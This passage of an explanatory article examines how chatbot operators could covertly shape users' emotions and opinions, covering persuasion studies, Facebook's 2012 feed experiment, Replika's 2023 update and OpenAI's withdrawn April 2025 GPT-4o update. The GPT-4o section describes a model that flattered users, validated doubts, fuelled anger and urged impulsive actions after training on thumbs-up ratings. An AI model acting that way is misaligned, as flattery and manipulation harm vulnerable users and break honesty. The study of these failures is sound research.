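# How the operator of a widely used AI system could shape its users' emotions and thinking

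## The argument and the operator's means of influence

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok work in much the same way. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from very large amounts of writing and produces text piece by piece. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters, plan their days and talk about their troubles. The company that runs a chatbot largely decides how it answers and can change this at any time. The question is how much power this gives the company over what users think and feel.

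### Who counts as an operator

The operator is whoever can change what a deployed AI system says to its users, usually the company that runs the system. Sometimes a state directs that company. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese firm whose model follows Communist Party policy because Chinese law requires it. A business that licenses a model and builds a product on it is also an operator to its own customers, although the model's supplier can still change what the model says.

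Users, advertisers and propagandists also influence what chatbots write, but from a weaker position than the operator. A user steers only their own conversation. An advertiser pays for a place in or beside the answers, on the operator's terms. An outside propagandist can have a chatbot write a thousand posts but must then find readers, whereas the operator already has an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI rather than to those who use it.

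### Eight means of influence

Marc Faddoul, who directs AI Forensics, a group that investigates algorithms, described an "algorithmic influence stack" in a 2026 column in the Taipei Times. The layers he lists are training data, training on feedback, web search, system prompts and safety filters. An operator can also influence users through memory, the interface and the replacement of whole models.

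The operator's influence begins with training data. The operator chooses the text the model learns from, and so affects which facts and framings appear in the model's answers. Elon Musk's Grokipedia, a corporate-controlled encyclopedia, launched in October 2025 to give Grok an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia.

After a model has learned from a broad range of text, post-training sets its manner, values and refusals. Human raters, or other models applying written principles, score sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. According to Faddoul's *Taipei Times* column, Apple revised its training instructions after Donald Trump's second inauguration so that its AI would avoid calling his supporters "radical" or "extreme".

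The system prompt consists of written instructions that the operator gives the model before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The operator can put new instructions into effect without retraining the model, as xAI did in 2025 when it edited Grok's political instructions.

Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the results. The operator chooses which sources to search and how to rank them. If it moves one news agency to the top, answers about current events will shift even though the model has not changed. The operator can also use filters to block a question before the model receives it or cut an answer before the user reads it. Chinese chatbots use such filters to remove references to the Tiananmen Square massacre.

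Memory lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation into the next. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), the director of a research centre on mind and AI at Florida Atlantic University reports that ChatGPT, using only her past chats, gave accurate results for her on several standard personality tests. An operator with such profiles could tailor the same message to users with different personalities.

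The interface is everything around the text, including the default model, the buttons, the number of free messages and the placement of advertisements. Advertising also gives the operator a motive to influence users. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks.

Finally, the operator can swap one model for another, which can change tone, knowledge and refusals all at once. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans within the week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

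Operators use these means mostly for ordinary upkeep. OpenAI, for example, presented Luna as more accurate, reporting 62 per cent fewer factual errors than an earlier model on the company's own tests. The means also differ in how many people must take part. Retraining a model takes a team and much time, whereas one employee with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. The prompt change is also easier to keep secret if only that employee knows about it.

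### The argument in five premises

The case for worry about operators comes down to five claims.

1. One system holds conversations with a very large number of people.
2. A conversation with it can move a person's attitudes or mood, at least a little.
3. A single change by the operator alters everyone's conversations at about the same time and in the same direction.
4. The conversations are private, so neither users nor outsiders readily notice the change.
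5. Users rely on the system enough that they often do not check its answers elsewhere.

If all five premises hold, an operator can shift the feelings or opinions of a great many people without their knowledge. The first three determine how large the shift could be, and the last two explain why nobody would correct it.

The first premise looks the safest. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users for September and October 2026, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to the tally of company announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A far lower independent count would undermine the premise. So would evidence that most of those people use ChatGPT only briefly each week, for tasks like converting a recipe or repairing a spreadsheet, because the number of users would then have little to do with opinions.

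Studies relevant to the second premise usually measure attitude change in percentage points, where one point is one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to argue for set policy positions and found an average shift of 12.9 points immediately after one conversation. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. This supports the premise's "at least a little" for models instructed to persuade. Large trials would refute the premise if they compared a slanted chatbot with a neutral one in everyday use and found no difference in what users came to think.

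A rough calculation shows how the first two premises combine. Let *s* be the share of users whose conversations touch a given political question, and *d* the average lasting shift among them. The average shift across all users is then *s* × *d*. If *d* is 1.9 points and, for illustration, *s* is 5 per cent, sixty million people move by an average of 1.9 points, and the average across all users moves by about a tenth of a point. This is an estimate of attitude change and does not directly predict election results. The trials paid people to talk for a median of 14 minutes, so *d* is probably too high for one ordinary chat. It may be too low for people who come back every day, because the trials did not measure the effect of months of repetition.

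The third premise describes the biggest difference from older kinds of persuasion. When a campaign sends out ten thousand canvassers, each delivers the message differently, and their quirks partly cancel out. Some canvassers will also refuse an objectionable script or leak it. Copies of one model share the same quirks, so these don't cancel out, and no copy will leak the script to the press. The premise would be weaker if operators released changes to one small group at a time, or if the same instruction pushed different users in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

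The fourth premise, concealment, depends on a difference between chatbots and broadcasting. Rivals and reporters can watch a slanted television advertisement, but a chatbot user sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with. Researchers outside the companies mostly lack the data too, a complaint made at length in the Nautilus essay. But outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every day and compare the answers. If they regularly caught deliberate changes within days, including changes aimed only at certain users, the premise would be false.

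Reliance is the hardest to measure. *Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) points to people on the social network X who routinely ask Grok to check other people's claims, and to an MIT experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had written. The experiment concerned memory and effort in writing, so it is only indirect evidence about trust. *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), an article in the payments publication PYMNTS, cites the publication's own research that more than 60 per cent of consumers now begin daily planning, learning and shopping inside AI platforms. Those consumers may still check elsewhere afterwards. Records showing that people usually check, especially on contested questions, would be strong evidence against the fifth premise.

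### Persuasion, manipulation and influence that nobody intended

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude or behaviour through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. For example, a chatbot can persuade a user to get a vaccine by giving accurate reasons, but it manipulates the user if it invents a study or presses its case when they are frightened and alone.

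Influence is covert when the person affected does not know its source, its aim or that it is happening. An answer can influence a user covertly even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the operator may have told the model to favour one side while the user assumes the answer is neutral.

Reasonable people could classify some cases either way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. True statements that arrive faster than a reader can weigh them do not deceive anyone, but they may persuade partly because the reader cannot keep up.

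Intent also matters because it determines which remedy fits. A rule can forbid deliberate steering, but some influence is unintended. For example, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, can develop during post-training if raters give agreeable answers higher scores, even though nobody asked for flattery. A ban on deliberate steering wouldn't cover this kind of influence, which has to be tested for.

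The Nautilus essay proposes a broader effect of the same kind. Its author suspects that chatbots lead users with similar personalities and histories towards similar conclusions, which she calls "intellectual leveling". Her evidence is thin. It consists of transcripts that worried users sent her, many about whether chatbots are conscious. She acknowledges that confirmation bias might explain the pattern, and the idea is best treated as a hypothesis.

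Unintended influence can also reach people who don't use the system. In AI-mediated communication, people communicate through text that an AI has written, edited, summarised or explained, so a slant in the model may reach anyone who reads that text.

An unintended effect can become intended if the operator learns of it and chooses to keep it. For example, an operator might discover that a new model makes lonely users more attached to it and that these users also spend more, and then leave the model in place.

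### Power that nobody uses

None of this shows that any operator has done wrong. But republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, holds that users could have a complaint even if no operator ever did wrong. Its leading modern proponent, Philip Pettit of Princeton, counts people as free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). Domination, in this view, means living under such a capacity.

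The standard illustration is an enslaved person whose master happens to be kind and leaves him alone. Republicans hold that he is still unfree because the master could whip him at any time. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, he would be largely free and would become freer as he learned to keep the master in a good mood, which republicans find absurd. Kreuder offers a closer parallel to chatbots, in which a vengeful and unpredictable uncle pays for a student's medical training. The money helps her, but her prospects now depend on his whims.

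In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) uses Pettit's three-part test for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton applies the test to social media and digital advertising, but it also applies to chatbots.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) counts misrepresenting a person's options as interference, whether by deceiving them or by manipulating their understanding. A chatbot that described a medicine or a candidate falsely on its operator's instructions would qualify. The operator's capacity to interfere in this way depends on the second premise, because if the model's answers influence nobody, the operator has little power to dominate. Whether it could interfere with impunity depends on the law and on its chance of getting caught. As for the choices at stake, *Making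 Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas) argues that the basic liberties people need to function as equals in society increasingly depend on AI systems.

Pettit argues that people can be dominated without knowing it, but that the dominating party must know it has the power. An operator that has never measured its model's effect on opinion may therefore have the means of influence but lack power in Pettit's sense until it tests for that effect and sees the result.

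The obvious objection is that unused power harms nobody. Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Robert Goodin make a version of it, arguing that "domination" is an obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference. On that view, an operator with strong commercial reasons to stay honest leaves its users almost as free as they were before. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Her example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is closer to the case of chatbots. Someone with a natural gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings. If that ability were enough for domination, every persuasive person would dominate the gullible people around them, and the term would mean much less.

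Pettit answers the first version by saying that the risk may be low because the master is gentle or because the law restrains him, and that only the law makes him less of a master. The reply to Friedman is that a power counts as dominating when its holder can use it without penalty, whereas her charmer faces fraud law, suspicious relatives and the bank. The practical question about an operator is therefore what would happen to it if it slanted its answers. Its freedom to do so is reduced by regulators, rivals, staff willing to speak out, and audits, which are systematic tests of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, run by the operator or by outsiders. On this view, a company's promise of neutrality does not help, because the company keeps the same power to slant answers.

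The reply is a good reason to build checks before anyone abuses the power, but it does less to show that users have already been harmed. The enslaved man and the dependent student adjust their behaviour to suit someone else, which is much of why their position is degrading. Few people watch what they say for fear of OpenAI. Anyone who claims that an operator has changed users' minds still needs evidence that it has.

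### The sceptical case

Sceptics doubt that the evidence will amount to much, and they can point to a long record of failed persuasion. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in general elections was zero. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are much less gullible than commonly believed. He argued that they compare messages with what they already believe and consider the source's interests, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

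Even the strongest findings for AI come with similar cautions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing attitudes and limited attention have historically held back lasting changes of opinion at scale, and that AI does not obviously remove either limit. They add that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill. But an operator with a billion users already has that reach. Mercier's point about sources also applies less to chatbots. People discount a party's leaflet because they know who paid for it, whereas a chatbot's answer carries no such warning. People in the trials also appeared largely unable to tell the chatbot's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

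Sceptics can also point to competition. Google says that a billion people use its Gemini app each month, and Meta has claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports. ChatGPT's figure is weekly, so it is not directly comparable. Someone who puts the same question to two rival products has a fair chance of noticing when one has become slanted. Such comparison protects best against deliberate steering by a single company. It does little against a habit such as flattery if rival models share it, and nothing where one government instructs every company in its territory.

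The last sceptical point is that users can leave. ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 after a backlash against its GPT-5 model and under growing competition, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS summarises, and it reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Annoying users does hurt an operator's business. Radsch answers that companies build AI into devices, browsers and office software to lock people in, until opting out becomes "functionally impossible". That overstates the case for chatbots, since users can download a rival for free. But habit and stored memories do discourage switching, and OpenAI claimed in 2026 that ChatGPT drew six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. The larger difficulty is that people leave over changes they notice. Users could see that GPT-5 was different from the model they had liked,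 but they would not notice a tilt of a few points in the answers on one subject.

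## Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions

In January 2012, long before chatbots were common, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week and measured the wording of what they then posted. It did not tell them about the change, and they did not notice it. The news feed is the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Friends post more than anyone can read, so Facebook's software ranks the posts and leaves some out, and the company constantly tests changes to the ranking. The 2012 experiment became a standard example of an operator altering its users' feelings, although the evidence that it did so is weaker than its fame suggests.

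### What Facebook withheld

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two experiments that ran side by side. Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, and his co-authors had been at Cornell University. Facebook withheld some friends' posts containing positive words from users' feeds in one experiment, and some containing negative words in the other. Each time a user loaded the feed, every such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and Facebook did not filter private messages.

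Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds had a similar share of posts removed at random. The researchers needed two control groups because 46.8 per cent of posts contained positive words and 22.4 per cent contained negative ones, so withholding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts as withholding a tenth of the negative ones. Around 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week.

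The researchers sorted the posts using a program called LIWC, which checks each word against lists of positive and negative words. A post counted as emotional if it contained even one listed word. The researchers then used LIWC to calculate what share of each person's own words was positive or negative.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
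| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

A point here is 1% of all the words a person wrote. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another.

These changes are very small. The participants wrote about 122 million words in total, or just under 200 each. A fall of 0.1 points is one word in a thousand, or roughly one fewer positive word for every five people over the week. People also wrote 3.3 per cent less when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3 per cent less when it withheld negative ones.

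### Why word counts are a weak measure of feeling

Kramer and colleagues inferred users' emotions from the wording of their posts rather than asking them how they felt. They justified this by citing evidence that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported well-being and physiological measures. But LIWC counts words and can't recognise negation or irony. "I am not happy" contains a positive word, and so does "Great, the car has died again". These errors occur in all the groups, so they probably did more to obscure a real effect than to create a false one.

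A bigger problem is that a feed can change what people write without changing their mood. If a friend's engagement announcement disappears from the feed, fewer people will post something cheerful about it. Someone whose feed looks gloomy may also hold off on boasting about a holiday. Kramer and colleagues argued that users were not just copying their friends' wording, because withholding negative posts also made people use more positive words. That counts against simple copying, but tact or a change of subject could produce the same pattern.

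Another Facebook study from the same year has the same weakness. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and of messages by their friends in other cities where it was dry. Using rain was a clever way to avoid tampering with feeds, but the study still measured emotion by what people wrote.

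### When a tiny average effect matters

Kramer and colleagues accepted that their effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale. They calculated that even an effect of *d* = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates in early 2013. That calculation may well be right, but a large total doesn't show that the harm was large. If everyone writes one fewer cheerful word every five weeks, nobody is noticeably worse off, however many people there are.

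An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in fifty moved by a full standard deviation and the others did not move at all. In a group of 155,000, the second case would mean a marked change in 3,100 people. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

Small effects matter more in elections, because votes are added up and a few can decide the result. Facebook also took part in an experiment on voting. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, studied all adult American users who visited the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and photographs of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the reminder without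 the photographs, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The reminder with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the version without faces had no measurable effect. From this, Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, counting only people they could match to a record. The standard error of the direct effect was 0.17 points, so anything from about 0.06 to 0.72 points is plausible. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*). The repeat covered 120 million users, according to AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference abstract that again stressed the role of strong social ties.

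A reminder to vote that goes to everyone may not help either side, but one that goes only to some people could. In a 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagined Mark Zuckerberg using people's "likes" to predict their politics and withholding the reminder from those likely to vote against his preferred candidate. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering".

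The arithmetic shows when such a plan could work. Let *M* be the number of people reminded, *t* the rise in turnout and *a* the share of them who really support the favoured candidate. The candidate's net gain is then

*M* × *t* × (2*a* − 1)

because each opponent whom the reminder brings out cancels one supporter. If *a* is one half, the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the company guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time and that *t* is 0.39 points. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. About 230,000 well-aimed reminders would have been enough to reverse that. But take a state with six million voters and a margin of five points, or 300,000 votes. The company would need to remind 128 million people there, which is impossible. Even if friends spread the effect and made it five times as large, it would need more than 25 million.

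Zittrain also argued that a company could exert this influence secretly. Everybody could see when Google blacked out its logo in January 2012 to protest against an anti-piracy bill, but users of a personal feed, like those of a chatbot, have nothing to compare it with. The people with the best reason to complain, those who never received the reminder, would probably not know that others had. The fear of losing users, which he considered the main restraint, would therefore be weak. He nevertheless opposed a legal ban because of free-speech concerns. He preferred to encourage companies to become "information fiduciaries", an idea associated with Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, with duties to users like those of a doctor or lawyer. Such a company would promise not to personalise feeds for its own ideological ends, and would let users see an unpersonalised version.

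Zittrain offered the election plot as a hypothetical and did not claim that Facebook had done it. His argument is strongest as a point about what Facebook could do. The company had the audience, predictions of users' political views and a tested message, and it could have withheld that message from some users without breaking its own terms.

### The dispute over consent

The experiment caused an outcry when the paper appeared in June 2014, almost two and a half years after it was run. The company's defence in the paper was that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy, as all users do when they create an account. Software had counted the positive and negative words, so the researchers never read anyone's posts. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook had run the experiment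 for its own internal purposes.

The following month the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the American federal standard for research on people. He stood by the decision to publish the study but was concerned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting participants opt out.

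Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that experiments like Facebook's manipulate content on a huge scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. They observed Twitter users instead.

Facebook's defence that users consented by accepting its data policy is weak, because hardly anyone who accepts such a policy expects the company to test whether it can make them sadder. But it is hard to limit this objection to academic research, since Facebook could have run the same test without publishing it and faced no outside review. Users learned of the experiment only because the researchers wanted to publish it in a journal.

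### Experiments on feeds since 2023

Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without the platform's help and to ask people directly how they feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could change their feed before they saw it. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts lower for one group and added more of them for another. The researchers compared each group with its own control group.

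The detailed figures come from the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and cooled by 2.48 among those who saw more. In answers to questions placed in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 in the first group, and both rose by similar amounts in the second. Calm and excitement did not change.

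This is much better evidence about feelings than a word count, but it concerns a brief reaction, because the questions appeared right after the place where the hostile post was or would have been. In a survey after the experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in emotion.

Most participants did not realise what had happened, and about 74 per cent said the extension had not affected their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team had removed no posts and only changed their order. That is accurate for the group who saw fewer hostile posts, but for the other group, the team added posts taken from other participants' feeds.

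Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 election, their browser extension applied one of five feed rankings, most of them meant to reduce political hostility. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being. Only three of the ten outcomes they had specified in advance changed significantly, so the result on hostility needs repeating. The small effect interests them because a platform could apply such a change to all its users at once and keep it running indefinitely.

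Both teams designed their own rankings, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one X actually used. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These figures are differences in the share of people who hold a view, so they are not comparable with the warmth scores.

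Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This would also explain why academics working with Meta in 2020 found no political effect when they turned off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. An operator may therefore be unable to undo a slant by reversing the change that caused it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who don't.

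The experiment did not change participants' party allegiance or well-being. It also does not show that anyone at X intended the algorithm's slant. Earlier research had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### How a feed differs from a chatbot

A feed can only show what people have written, so Piccardi's team had to find enough hostile posts in other people's feeds to show participants more of them. Because a chatbot writes its own words, it can produce a new argument for one person, answer their objection and adjust its tone to their mood. Unlike the posts in the 2012 experiment, its replies are addressed to the user in particular, which may be one reason updates to chatbots such as Replika and GPT-4o could affect users' feelings.

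Readers can also discount a post from an activist they distrust, as they would a political party's leaflet, but a chatbot's answer has no similar sign that it may be biased.

But a feed can put a message in front of people who never asked about politics, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what its users bring up. The voting reminder also worked only when it showed the faces of friends. A chatbot that tells someone to vote is closer to the version without faces, which had no effect, so the 340,000 votes are a poor guide to what a chatbot could do.

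## Replika and GPT-4o: chatbot updates that changed how users felt

The maker of Replika changed its chatbots in February 2023. Unlike the people in Facebook's experiment, Replika's users noticed the change, and many described their grief in public.

### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika is an app for creating an AI companion, which is a chatbot designed for a lasting relationship rather than for tasks. Basic conversation is free. In 2023, a subscription of about $20 a month, or $300 for life, included erotic role-play and let users choose whether the companion was a friend, partner or spouse. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

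On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave Luka, the company behind Replika, 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or whether it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let everyone who had signed up before February return to their original companion.

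De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 posts in Replika forums from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13 per cent of posts) to 63 (0.65 per cent). Posts mentioning refunds rose even more, from 3 to 321, so part of the reaction was ordinary anger about a paid feature.

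The researchers found no such rise in negativity over the same weeks of 2022, or around a different Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness and 60 blamed changes in the companion. This is good evidence that the update upset some people, but it can't show how many, because Replika had about 2.5 million active users and upset users are more likely to post than contented ones.

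In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, while others read that it behaved as before. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 51 in the first group and 8 in the second. Expected mourning over the cold companion fell to 39 when the company also offered a way back to the old version. In a further experiment, some users imagined an improved companion that could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Their expected mourning was 40, compared with 14 for users who imagined no change. Random assignment means the imagined changes caused these differences, but the experiments measured only how people expected to feel about an imaginary event.

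### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. The company began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April 2025, and all users had it by Friday. The new version flattered people. OpenAI said it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

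OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. It said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and described the training.

In post-training, OpenAI favours answers that score well on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and to users' liking. In its simplest form the total score is a weighted sum,

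*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

where each *r* is the score on one signal and each *w* is the weight that the company gives that signal.

Adding a new signal can produce flattery that nobody asked for. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.54. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.66 to 0.62.

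The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, changed how memory worked, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user also added to the flattery. OpenAI made this diagnosis itself, within days.

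OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Staff who tried the model by hand had no instruction to look for sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

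OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was likely to favour a more flattering model because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had pushed the model towards flattery. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it.

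OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let personality problems block a launch. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend of the heart and wrote, "I cried all morning."

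Grief was only one reason users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 402 (27 per cent) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one. Other people had built their work around GPT-4o or resented losing the right to choose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by theme and put about 10 per cent under user rights and AI governance. Another theme was complaints about how OpenAI managed the switch, including the notice it gave.

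OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and that it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of those who remained tried to build their own versions before the deadline. This was easier because OpenAI kept the model available to software developers.

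The 0.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the total includes people on the free plan, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. A count of daily users also doesn't measure how attached they were.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compared 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms, including Replika's and both of GPT-4o's. For 19 of the disruptions, they collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used each forum's earlier posts and three unrelated forums to estimate how people would have written without the change, then compared that estimate with what they wrote. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed or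 restricted something the relationship depended on.

Do and colleagues included a change only if it had drawn documented complaints or had cut users off from their companion altogether, so their study can't show how often updates upset people. The mood of a forum can also change because different people start posting.

### Trials that varied the chatbot's manner

Experiments can answer questions that forum posts cannot, because the researchers decide who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal,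 impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups. They used system prompts to make the two voices differ.

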